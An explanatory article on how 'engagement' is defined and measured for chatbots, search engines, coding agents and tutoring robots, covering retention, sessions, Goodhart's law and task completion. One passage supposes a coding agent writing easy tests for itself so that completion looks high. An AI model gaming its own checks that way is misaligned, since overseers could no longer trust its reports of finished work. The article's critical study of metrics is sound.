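# Engagement as a metric for chatbots and other software agents

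## What engagement means and how it is counted

Engagement is a user's involvement with a system, such as a search engine, video game, tutoring robot or chatbot. Researchers in human-computer interaction have written about it since the 1990s, and companies have long used it to judge how well their websites and apps are doing. Chatbot developers adopted the term, and when they report that a new model is more engaging, they may mean that people enjoyed it more, that their conversations were longer, or that more of them returned the next day.

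Involvement is a construct, something that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators, much as psychologists infer attention from reaction times. To measure it, they need an operationalisation, a rule that turns the construct into a number, such as "sent a message on at least three days this week". That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. How good a proxy is depends on what it stands for, and people have used "engagement" to mean at least three things: the user's experience, a pattern of behaviour in the logs, and a process in which two parties start, keep up and end an interaction.

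### Engagement as an experience

In *What is User Engagement?*, O'Brien and Toms (2008) gave the foundational account of engagement as an experience. They first listed its likely attributes, drawing on research on play, aesthetics, people's interaction with information, and flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for total absorption in an activity. Then they interviewed 17 people in two Canadian cities who shopped online, searched the web, watched educational webcasts or played video games. Each talked for 30 to 45 minutes about a recent time they had felt engaged. From this work, O'Brien and Toms defined engagement as a quality of the user's experience, marked by challenge, aesthetic and sensory appeal, feedback, novelty, interactivity, a sense of control and of time, awareness, motivation, interest and emotion.

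Engagement, as O'Brien and Toms describe it, requires less than flow does. Flow requires people to do something for its own sake and lose track of the world around them. O'Brien and Toms allow that someone can be engaged with software they have to use, or while doing several other things.

The interviews also suggested that engagement has four stages. At the point of engagement, something attracts the user's attention, such as the look of a page or a news story close to their interests. Sustained engagement lasts as long as the user stays interested, keeps getting feedback and finds the challenge tolerable. Disengagement comes when the user is bored or tired, the phone rings, or the task is done. Re-engagement may follow within minutes or on another day, and the user can go through the whole cycle several times in one sitting.

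Disengagement was not always a failure, since some people disengaged because they had what they came for and were pleased when they stopped. An earlier study of presentation software had linked more interaction to more engagement, but in these interviews engagement depended on whether the interaction suited the task. The 17 volunteers were well educated, mostly under 35, and all speaking from memory. Their accounts provide terms for describing the experience but can't establish how common any part of it is, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

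### Engagement as a process between two parties

Robot builders needed a definition of engagement that a machine could act on. *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, a mid-2000s paper by Sidner, Lee and colleagues, described engagement as the process by which the parties to an interaction start, maintain and end their perceived connection to each other. Because this definition includes ending the connection, a conversation that closes with a proper goodbye counts as successful.

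Their robot, Mel, was a stationary penguin in glasses. It greeted visitors, followed their faces with its head and took them through a demonstration of a drinking glass that senses when it needs a refill. If a visitor failed to take a turn in the conversation, the software treated the silence as a sign of disengagement and Mel asked whether they wished to stop. (Mel was pushier at the outset. In the sample conversation a visitor who declines the demonstration gets "Come on. Try it!")

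Sidner and colleagues then ran an experiment in which measures of the three meanings gave different results. Thirty-seven people went through the demonstration with the same spoken script. For 20 of them, Mel also turned its head, pointed and moved its wings; for the other 17, only the beak moved once the robot had found the visitor's face. The gestures increased engagement on the behavioural measures. People stayed longer (217.7 seconds on average against 183.1) and looked back at the robot more often (about 20 times against 13). They also judged the gesturing robot's movements more appropriate. But they liked it no better (4.78 against 4.96 on a seven-point scale, not a significant difference), reported no greater sense of involvement, and learned no more about the glass. They also rated it much less reliable, at 3.84 against 5.19.

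Sidner and colleagues took the length of the interaction as a measure of overall interest. It may have been, but some of the extra 35 seconds may also be the time Mel, the penguin robot, took to turn its head and point. The samples are small and nobody in them had met Mel before, so the size of these effects is unknown for a robot that people see daily. Still, a developer would have judged the robot a success from interaction time alone but decided it needed more work from the reliability ratings alone.

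*Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers from 2001 to 2019 on robots and virtual characters, and found Sidner's wording to be the most common example of a process definition. Bohus and Horvitz had extended Sidner's definition to cover joining, abandoning, suspending and resuming an interaction. Other papers treat engagement as a state that a person is either in or not in. Poggi defines it as the value a participant places on being together with the other party and continuing the interaction.

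The review also separates social engagement, which is engagement with the agent, from task engagement, which is engagement with the activity. The distinction matters for assistants because someone fixing a program with a chatbot's help may be deep in the code and hardly notice the chatbot. A design that draws attention to the chatbot would then raise social engagement while distracting the person from the task. Yet Oertel and colleagues also write that these agents share the goal of having users continue interacting with them, which is narrower than anything in Sidner's definition. One long-term study they cite sorts people into those who drop out, those who are moderately engaged and those who are highly engaged, a use of "engagement" that is close to attendance.

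### Engagement as behaviour

A company with millions of users usually measures engagement from its logs of their behaviour, using time spent, number of turns and return visits. It can't film that many faces, and few users will fill in a questionnaire.

Most engagement metrics are based on the session, a continuous stretch of use that ends after a period of inactivity. The measurer chooses the length of that period. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, reads for 40 minutes and then asks a follow-up. This counts as two sessions with a 30-minute cutoff but one with a one-hour cutoff. The choice affects every per-session average, including conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in a session.

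Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated interval. If 1,000 people sign up on the first of the month and 400 of them use the product a week later, seven-day retention is 40%. "A week later" may mean exactly on the seventh day or at any time in the second week, and the interval may be three months or, in a label that Meta trained a model to predict, six hours. Active users are the distinct people who use a product in a day, a week or a month. This number can rise while retention falls if new people arrive faster than old ones leave. It also depends on what counts as use, since opening an app by mistake and writing in it for an hour can both make a person active for the day.

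Developers run A/B tests to find out whether a change to the product affects any of these numbers. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Because users are assigned to versions at random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the change, which is why companies trust these tests over almost any other evidence. The test does not measure anything the company did not record or anything that happens after it ends.

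A company's choice of engagement measure can become an issue in court. In August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company's goal was to increase teens' "sessions", not their time in the app, though he admitted that time had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Two assistants, Alder and Birch, have similar users, each of whom brings 20 tasks over 30 days. Alder answers immediately but is often only half right, so its users return three times a day to fix the results. Birch asks several questions before it starts and usually finishes the task in one session.

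| Average per user over 30 days | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | 240 | 90 |
| Sessions (30-minute cutoff) | 60 | 10 |
| Turns per session | 5 | 12 |
| Days active | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks finished, of 20 | 12 | 18 |

Alder leads on minutes and days active, while Birch leads on turns per session and tasks finished. Alder's users spend an average of 20 minutes per finished task, and Birch's spend five. Lengthening the inactivity cutoff from 30 minutes to eight hours puts Alder ahead on turns per session too, without any change in user behavior. Alder's three daily visits merge into one session of 15 turns, while Birch's single daily visit stays at 12.

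These figures alone don't show that Alder is the worse product. If many of its users practised Spanish with it for a few minutes morning, noon and night, 20 active days would be roughly what they were hoping for, and "tasks finished" would not measure what they came for. That measure is also a proxy. Somebody has to judge when a task is finished, and in the log a user who gives up in silence looks much like one who is satisfied.

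### One construct or a label

The word "engagement" covers Mel's visitors, O'Brien and Toms's shoppers and Alder's daily users, so it may not have a single meaning. Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What is User Engagement?*, published seventeen years after O'Brien and Toms's paper of the same title. They searched for papers on user engagement published from 1993 to 2023, screened 1,478 and kept 241. Sixty of those never define the term. The definitions in the other 181 make 16,290 pairs, and the team scored each pair for similarity of meaning with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that converts text into lists of numbers so that software can compare it. A score of 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. 95.8% of pairs scored below 0.5, and about half of all pairs scored below 0.2.

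Definitions of engagement differ even among people who study the same kind of product. Social media research supplied the most definitions, 26, and 79.6% of 324 pairs of them fell below 0.5. Jansen and colleagues call the problem fractal, meaning that the disagreement looks the same at close range. But a shared subject does seem to help, since about a fifth of the social media pairs reached 0.5, against one in 24 across the whole collection.

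The similarity scores need care because the definitions run from two words ("salient intermediary") to 72, and a short definition and a long one can be compatible and still score low. It is also hard to know how bad a score below 0.5 is without comparable scores for a term that everybody thinks is well defined. The team's reading of the definitions' content is firmer evidence. Of the 181 definitions, 63.0% mention the user's behaviour towards the system, 56.9% mention feelings and 27.6% mention thinking, such as attention. Thirty-eight mention only behaviour, which makes engagement mean the same as use.

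The articles were just as varied in how they measured engagement. Of the 241 articles, 125 (51.9%) measured activity, such as time on a site or number of posts. The paper reports that 83 articles (34.4%) used self-report, but its breakdown of combinations adds up to 102. Only 34 articles combined different kinds of measure. Jansen and colleagues illustrate the problem with relying on one kind by pointing out that users who click a lot may be enjoying themselves or may be unable to find what they want.

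They advise researchers to stop treating engagement as a construct for now and to use it as a categorical label for whichever measures a study has chosen and specified. They also say researchers should be wary of comparing results based on different measures, break the term into parts such as attention, and agree on standards within their own communities before attempting a universal one. Engagement lacks the shared definition and unit that let physicists treat force as a single thing.

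O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018), in *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, defend engagement as a construct with several dimensions. They use the User Engagement Scale, a 31-item questionnaire that O'Brien and Toms built to cover six dimensions: focused attention, perceived usability, aesthetic appeal, novelty, felt involvement, and endurability, which is roughly whether the experience was a success and worth repeating. They re-analysed the 427 and 779 responses behind the original scale, added 344 new ones from a digital library project, and found four dimensions. Attention, usability and aesthetics remained separate, while the other three merged into one. Earlier studies of Facebook users, gamers, news readers and people searching the web had also pointed to four.

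This is hard to explain on the label view, since a mere heading gives no reason for people's answers to fall into the same groups in one setting after another. But the finding supports only a construct of felt experience, measured by asking people about it. Researchers who compared the scale with behavioural or physiological measures got mixed results, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that time on task may indicate either engagement or frustration and disorientation. They add that researchers who use only one part of the scale, such as focused attention, should report that they measured a component of engagement, and Jansen's team asks for the same thing.

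In *Rethinking (Dis)engagement in human-computer interaction*, O'Brien, Roll and colleagues (2021) keep the concept of engagement but object to treating longer and more frequent use as desirable and stopping as a fault. They would judge engagement by the user's goals and sense of agency, look beyond usage data, and drop "engagement-for-engagement's sake".

Jansen's advice seems right for logs but too strong for questionnaires. Researchers who have given users the full scale can fairly speak of engagement and mean something others have also measured, but those who have counted minutes should write "minutes". Neither camp supports inferring an experience from a count, which is an easy mistake to make when both are called "engagement".

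### What a returning user reveals

Engagement counts can be defended without a theory of experience by appealing to revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced to economics in 1938. It holds that what people choose from the options open to them is evidence of what they prefer, and often better evidence than what they say. A chatbot user can leave at any time and easily switch to a rival product. Curiosity may explain the first visit, but by the tenth, the user knows what the chatbot is like and still chooses to use it over doing something else. The user also knows far more about their own life than the developer does, or than a researcher with views on how people should spend their time.

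Return visits are counted for every user, while surveys, the obvious alternative, cover only those who choose to answer. People also shade their survey answers towards what sounds respectable. O'Brien and Toms's interviews give the argument some support, because people went back to applications that had served them well before, and the paper treats the likelihood of return as a strong predictor of a system's success. A developer who overrides users' repeated, informed choices needs strong evidence that the users are mistaken about their own good.

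The standard objection is that people can want what they do not value on reflection. Smoking every hour does not show that a smoker would choose to smoke if he considered it calmly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires from desires about one's desires, and the smoker may want the cigarette while wanting not to want it. Economists make a similar point with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. Four of O'Brien and Toms's 17 interviewees described feeling guilty about putting other things off to use an application, and the gamers seemed to have the most trouble stopping. The paper does not settle when, if ever, intense engagement becomes addiction.

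A defender of the counts could reply that people also feel guilty about novels and afternoon naps, and that what someone tells an interviewer on reflection may be what they think they ought to say. So reflective answers need checking too. The count is misleading for users who, when asked calmly and more than once, say they would rather use the software less but keep failing to, though probably not for those who are just a bit sheepish about it. Retention figures include both groups without distinguishing them.

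People also return for reasons that have little to do with preference. One shopper in the interviews described an online store that mailed her coupons. Some people came back because the system had ended their session before they were done, like the gamer who needed several attempts to get through one stage. A log records all of these as returns. A choice also shows only how someone ranks the available options. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night has shown that they prefer it to the other ways they could spend the evening, but a differently built chatbot might have served them better.

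The argument from revealed preference also holds only if nobody is trying to raise the return rate itself. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and it applies to any proxy that people have a reason to increase.

A small model makes the mechanism plain. Let the usage count of one version of a product be U = V + N, where V is the use that comes from real benefit to the user and N is the use that comes from everything else: habit, reminders, answers that need a second visit. A developer tries many versions and keeps one whose U is higher than average by some amount d. If V and N vary independently across versions, and both follow bell curves, the average gain in V is

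d × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)),

where var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. When V and N vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, and a developer could live with that. But improvements in real benefit are hard to find, and new reminders are easy. As the versions on trial come to differ mostly in N, the real share shrinks towards zero.

The fraction can fall below zero. If the features that raise N also lower V, the numerator becomes var(V) + cov(V, N), where the covariance is negative. Once that covariance is larger in size than var(V), picking the version with the highest count means picking, on average, a version that is worse for its users. Alder's half-right answers are one such feature, since they bring people back by failing to help them. If the harm is milder, choosing by the count still does some good, so Goodhart's law doesn't rule out every usage target, and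 the amount of harm depends on which features are easy to change.

An A/B test doesn't solve this problem, because it can show very precisely that a version raises U but doesn't separate V from N. To learn about V, the developer has to measure something else, such as whether the work got done or what users think of the product a month later. If that measure becomes the new target, it is subject to the same pressure.

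## Search engines and task agents, where less contact can mean success

A bug in an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so the faulty version looked like a success on two metrics that executives watched. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, attribute both increases to the poor results. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relatively good beside the search results. The researchers compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

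### What Bing chose to count

One of Bing's long-term goals was query share, its portion of all the distinct queries that people type into search engines in a month. Microsoft could easily count only its own queries, so the team split that number into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

Sessions here have a 30-minute cutoff, and a query that someone immediately repeats within half an hour counts once.

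An experiment can't measure a change's effect on the number of users, because the experimenter decides how many people get each version. Queries per session should usually fall when results improve, since people need fewer attempts. But it also falls when people give up, so Bing's team wanted it low only if users were still completing their tasks. Sessions per user therefore became a key part of how Bing judged experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. The team would have preferred tasks per user but had no good way to identify tasks.

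A hypothetical example shows why it matters to separate queries per session from sessions per user. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. With a worse version of the search engine, they need 2.4 queries per session and are slightly less willing to return, so they have only 9.5 sessions a month. Total queries rise 14% to 22,800, while sessions per user fall 5%.

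Sessions per user still counts returns, so using it to measure success relies on the revealed-preference argument. That argument is fairly strong for search because few people search for fun. But a failed search can also bring someone back, as Alder's half-right answers did.

### Leaving without a click

Search companies used to treat a query with no click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) argued that this was often wrong. In good abandonment, the results page itself meets the user's need, so the user has no reason to click or search again. For example, someone who looks up the weather in New York can read the forecast on the results page and leave.

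The three Google researchers examined 3,600 queries from the United States, Japan and China after which users neither clicked a result nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query. The share was highest on American phones, at 54.8%, and lowest on Japanese PCs, at 19.0%. These shares are upper bounds, since Google's actual pages clearly or possibly contained the answer for only about 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of the PC ones. One person who wanted the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport left without finding it, and a click log can't distinguish that person from someone who read the forecast on the results page and left.

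The problem has grown now that search engines write answers at the top of the page. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed search sessions, including video recordings. They judged that 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries had succeeded and that 6.5% of 5,009 clicked queries had failed. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so these are not rates for Bing as a whole.

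The team then trained models to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour. An abandoned query looks successful if the user spent time on the page, didn't scroll straight down and didn't rephrase the question in a way that suggests struggle. On abandoned queries, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) was 0.68. Guessing would score 0.5, and Microsoft's previous rule scored 0.45.

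Hwang and colleagues averaged these predictions over a session and compared the resulting measure with sessions per user. In 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed, the new measure moved the same way in seven, the opposite way in one and not clearly in four. Across about 4,000 other experiments, it showed a significant change roughly 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. That makes it more useful for quick decisions, but a measure can also change more often because it responds to things other than success. The judges also inferred success from what they saw, since nobody asked the users.

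A rise in searches without clicks is weak evidence of better answers. Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket about an experiment from early 2026, recruited more than 1,000 people and used a browser extension to hide Google's AI-written summaries from some of them for two weeks. Where a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches with no click rose by 34.5%. People with the summaries searched just as often as those without them, and did not report better results or an easier time finding things. They may have saved a few seconds without noticing, but a company that counted every additional no-click search as a good abandonment would be claiming an improvement that its users didn't report.

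### Agents that work alone

A search takes seconds, while a coding agent may work for an hour after one instruction, reading files, editing code and running tests while the user does something else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, suggests that active users, chats and message volume may become less informative as such agents spread.

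It is no longer clear whether a usage figure counts a person's time or an agent's. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of running time a day, which is possible because they run several agents at once. Neither figure measures how long employees themselves spent on the work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Longer turns may mean that users trust the agent with harder jobs, but they can also mean that the agent is stuck, and a better model can shorten turns by doing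 the same job faster.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret, because they don't always mean the agent has failed. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it act without approving each step. Anthropic thinks experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every step, though they may also be attempting harder tasks. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own.

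In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Claude Code asked them a question in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than people interrupted. The samples differ, and the rules for what counts as a question may differ too, so neither rate can be assumed to hold for agents in general.

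A message to a coding agent may be a complaint or just the next instruction. *SWE-chat* classed 45.7% of prompts as pushback, such as a correction or a report that something had failed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset and instead refined it as they went, so long exchanges were a normal way for them to work. Somebody has to read the messages to tell these cases apart, and the distinctions can be fine. The instructions for classifying messages in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, count a question that casts doubt on the agent's choice as pushback, but not a message that adds information the agent couldn't have had.

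Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall in interventions alone would not show that Claude Code was working better, because staff who had stopped paying attention would also have intervened less.

### Completion, corrections and time saved

Task completion is the obvious replacement for usage counts, but the measured rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) had a model read about 400,000 sessions and judge whether users achieved their goals. For "verified success" it also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28–33% of the time and at least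 partial success 91–92% of the time, and a company could publish either range as its completion rate.

Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and it notes that managers' slightly higher scores may partly reflect a habit of saying when they have got what they asked for. Completion would also be a risky training target, because an agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones. Sessions can be missing from the record too. The average session in *SWE-chat* scored 73.2 out of 100 for success, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that this would drop to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded because users abandoned them with nothing to show.

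Correction rate is easier to collect, and a fall in it may mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes, but people correct only what they check. In the *SWE-chat* sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code saved to the project, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% where people and the agent wrote the code together. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, according to an automated scanner. Baumann and colleagues say the higher acceptance may reflect better-targeted work or less scrutiny, and the security flaws make it hard to be confident in the first explanation. Sessions can also succeed despite frequent correction, since 87.5% of all sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 even though users pushed back in nearly half of their prompts.

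Time saved is the measure closest to what people want when they delegate, but it depends on how long the job would have taken without the agent. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate that time for Codex requests. The share of individual users who sent at least one job estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. People were asking for bigger jobs, but they didn't necessarily save eight hours, because the agent may have failed, checking its work takes time, and nobody would have done some of these jobs by hand.

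Experiments can measure the difference directly. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Dillon and others in which workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email. There was limited evidence that the amount or mix of their work changed, so it is unclear what they gained from the time they saved.

Completion seems the best of these to start from, provided somebody checks a sample of finished jobs a few weeks later. A developer could then divide the user's minutes, including time spent reviewing and repairing the work, by the number of jobs that proved sound. This is the minutes-per-finished-task comparison that favoured Birch over Alder, excluding the hours the agent works alone.

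### Messages nobody asked for

Some assistants now contact users first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for Pro subscribers in September 2025. Each night ChatGPT researched topics suggested by a user's past chats and feedback, and it presented the results as cards in the morning. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said the feature's purpose was "not to keep you scrolling". Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that users would get five to 10 cards a day and described each as a possible excuse to start a conversation.

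A Pulse card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. This limits how much users have to read, but it makes their behavior harder to interpret, because some people will have asked a question just to keep the card. Others will have read a card, learned what they needed and done nothing more, which is good abandonment again. Pulse also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but those record only the views of people who press them.

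OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, cites "strong engagement with tasks" inside Pulse as evidence that people value a dedicated place for proactive work. The page gives no figure and doesn't define engagement, so readers can't tell whether people found the tasks useful or only opened them.

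A better test would withhold some messages at random. If people who don't receive a card about train tickets look for the same information themselves, or miss the booking date, the card was probably worth sending. This test would undercount pleasant surprises. One student quoted in OpenAI's announcement said Pulse had told him about trains he would never have thought to look up. The only way to learn the value of a card like that is to ask the recipient later whether they used it.

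A message that most people ignore can still be worth sending. Suppose a useful message saves five minutes and a useless one wastes 20 seconds. Sending messages then saves time on average if more than one in 16 is useful. But this calculation leaves out annoyance and the chance that people who have seen 15 useless messages will skip the next one.

Scheduled tasks avoid much of this guesswork, because a person who asks for a daily briefing has said they want one. Similarly, many of OpenAI's student testers began to find Pulse useful only once they told it what they wanted to see. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, who cares most about whether users still come back after three months, argued in an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) that unrequested messages are useful because many people never make such requests. He said that people are often too busy to delegate or don't know where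 to start, and that with Pulse "the model's prompting you". If he is right, counting requests would leave out the people Pulse was meant to help.

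## Tutoring robots that read engagement from behaviour

A pupil who has stopped following a lesson often says nothing, so a robot tutor that waits for questions will keep teaching. Robot builders have therefore tried to estimate engagement from a pupil's body and voice during the lesson. Mel, the penguin robot, followed a hand-written rule about missed turns, but many newer systems learn their rules from examples.

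### From camera to label

Cameras and microphones record the pupil, and software measures features such as head angle, gaze direction, the movement of each facial muscle and whether anyone is speaking. People watch a sample of the recordings and label each stretch, for example as "engaged" or "not engaged". A program called a classifier then learns from these examples which combinations of measurements go with each label. Once trained, it can label live video, and the robot can respond by giving a hint, turning towards the pupil or changing the difficulty.

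Ravandi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for User Engagement Detection in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 38 studies that used neural networks to detect engagement. Of these, 33 used facial features as input, 19 used head position and 14 used speech. Two used physiological sensors, and only one used the person's performance on the task. The reviewers think this reflects a habit of treating engagement as visible, and point out that people absorbed in a task tend to show less outwardly. A pupil concentrating on a sum may look much like a bored one. Only seven studies had the robot adapt to what it detected.

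A classifier can learn only what its labellers decided to call engagement. Experts labelled the recordings in 17 of the studies, while four relied on what users themselves reported. The labels also meant different things:

- Bartlett and colleagues used videos of children playing, and counted goal-oriented play as high engagement, aimless play as intermediate and no play as low. This is involvement with a task.
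- A widely used set of recordings shows the robot Pepper meeting visitors at a public exhibition. Its labels mark signs of falling engagement, based partly on how far away people stood and where they turned their heads, which is closer to attention to the robot.
- Mollahosseini and colleagues trained their system on faces sorted into 11 categories of emotion, so it detects something like enjoyment or distress.
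- Rajavenkatanarayanan and colleagues took the reading of a brain-wave headband as the true level of engagement.

A child who frowns at a puzzle with her back to the robot could score high on the first of these and low on the next two. Measures vary as much in the wider field. In their review, Oertel and colleagues counted the kinds of data used and found that video analysis made up 33.5%, questionnaires 22.2%, and task performance and application records 9.0%.

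The label also depends on the length of the interval being judged. Suppose two children study a map in silence for 20 seconds and then discuss it for 100. A detector that judges engagement by speech every ten seconds labels them disengaged twice, while one that averages over two minutes measures them as talking 83% of the time.

### Productive engagement

Nasir, Bruno and colleagues (2021), at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed using learning as the label in *What if Social Robots Look for Productive Engagement?* They define productive engagement as the level of engagement that maximises learning, which may be lower than the highest a robot could produce. They cite a study of logistics apprentices who planned warehouses on an interactive tabletop. These apprentices did better at the task than others using pencil and paper but learned no more, apparently because they were too busy moving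 things around to reflect.

The group looked for behaviour linked to learning by having 96 children aged nine to 12 play a game in pairs at two international schools. The children had to connect gold mines on a map with railway tracks as cheaply as possible, which mathematicians call the minimum spanning tree problem. One child could build tracks, and the other could see what they cost. They swapped roles every two edits, and both had to press a button to submit a solution. A small humanoid robot explained the game, gave feedback and offered occasional hints. Each child took a ten-question test before and after the game.

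*Many are the ways to learn* (Nasir, Kothiyal and colleagues, 2022) analysed 28 behaviours in the 32 pairs with complete data. The behaviours covered moves in the game, facial expression, gaze and speech. The researchers grouped the pairs by behaviour alone and then checked how much each group had learned.

| Group | Pairs | Learning gain (0 to 1) | Error in last solution | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
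| Expressive Explorers | 14 | 0.68 | 0.46 | Talked a lot, looked frustrated, consulted past solutions |
| Calm Tinkerers | 12 | 0.62 | 0.39 | Talked a lot, looked calm, corrected moves as they went |
| Silent Wanderers | 6 | 0.38 | 0.39 | Talked little, looked frustrated, reflected less |

The two groups that learned more also talked more than the Silent Wanderers, spoke over each other more and had fewer long pauses. In the transcripts, one pair spoke over each other while finishing each other's sentences, and another while arguing their way to an agreed move. An observer might have mistaken this overlapping speech for bickering, and some earlier research had linked it to poor collaboration among children.

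Looking at the robot or at one's partner didn't distinguish the groups, though many detectors rely on gaze. The Explorers and the Wanderers also showed similar amounts of apparent frustration. That measure was crude, because four of the six facial movements that counted as positive also counted as negative, including raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw. Half the pairs in the groups that learned failed at the game, as did half the Wanderers. A robot that rewarded eye contact, cheerful faces or correct answers would have misjudged many of these children.

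The evidence for these groups is limited. Only six pairs were Silent Wanderers, and only the Explorers learned significantly more than they did. The researchers formed the groups from behaviour, so the groups were bound to differ in behaviour. When they grouped the pairs by learning and performance instead, no single behaviour reliably separated any two groups. The game also gives each child half the information, so a pair can hardly solve it without talking. The amount of talk would be a poor guide to the engagement of a pupil writing an essay alone.

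### A robot that acted on the score

Nasir, Bruno and Dillenbourg (2024), in *Social robots as skilled ignorant peers for supporting learning*, turned the speech findings into a live score:

score = S × (2O + 1 − P) / 3

S is how much the pair talk, O is how much of their talk overlaps and P is how much of it consists of long pauses, each scaled from 0 to 1. A pair with S = 0.6, O = 0.5 and P = 0.4 scores 0.32, and a silent pair scores zero even if both children are thinking hard. The threshold for intervention was also 0.32, about halfway between the average score of the pairs that had learned more in the first study and that of the pairs that had learned less.

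The experiment involved 136 pupils aged 9 to 14 and two versions of the robot. One version, called Harry, picked a suggestion at random every two to four minutes. The other, Hermione, waited until the score, averaged over the past two minutes, fell below the threshold. It then urged the children to talk or, if they played like the Explorers or the Tinkerers, suggested a move that suited that way of playing. The final comparison covered 26 pairs with each version.

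Hermione's pairs learned no more than Harry's. Thirteen of them had above-average learning gains, compared with 18 of Harry's, a gap that chance could easily produce. Hermione was designed to raise engagement scores, but its pairs scored significantly lower than Harry's. Pupils found Hermione's suggestions slightly more useful, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Pairs with higher scores learned more with Harry, which ignored the score, but the score didn't predict learning with Hermione. This fits Goodhart's law, since a prompt to talk can raise the score whether or not the talk helps anyone understand the problem. But Hermione's pairs scored 0.33 on average, and the researchers suggest that the link with learning may hold only at higher levels. A weak link would also be easy to miss with 26 pairs. Every pair received suggestions of some kind, so the experiment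 can't show whether either robot was better than one that made none.

### Where detection could help

Two other experiments, both cited by Nasir and colleagues, give more reason for optimism. In one, by Szafir and Mutlu, a robot tracked students' attention through brain-wave sensors. When attention dropped, the robot spoke louder and used its gaze and gestures to regain it, and students recalled 43% more than with the baseline robot. In the other, Ramachandran and colleagues found that children learned more mathematics when a robot timed breaks to the individual child than when it offered them at fixed intervals. Both studies measured learning directly, so their evidence for adapting to the pupil doesn't depend on how engagement is defined.

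The case for reading engagement from behaviour is strongest for people who can't easily say that they are lost, tired or upset. Ravandi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues put a robot in the homes of seven autistic children and estimated their engagement from face, gaze, voice and performance in the activity. A therapist can't be in the house every day, and a robot that detects that a child has had enough can stop or try something easier. A teacher with 25 pupils has a milder version of the same problem. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds if the robot only offers a hint that the pupil can decline, but it does far more harm if it goes into a school report.

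### Errors, consent and acting attentive

Detectors may also misjudge some children more often than others. Many were developed on small, narrow samples. The headband study had 11 participants, all male graduate students, and another project tested its detector on three children. Autistic children may show interest without looking at anyone, and Ravandi and colleagues write that detectors for them need labels from experts. Speech measures have their own biases. Hermione's score rises when children talk over each other, which disadvantages children who stammer, are working in a second language or have learned not to interrupt.

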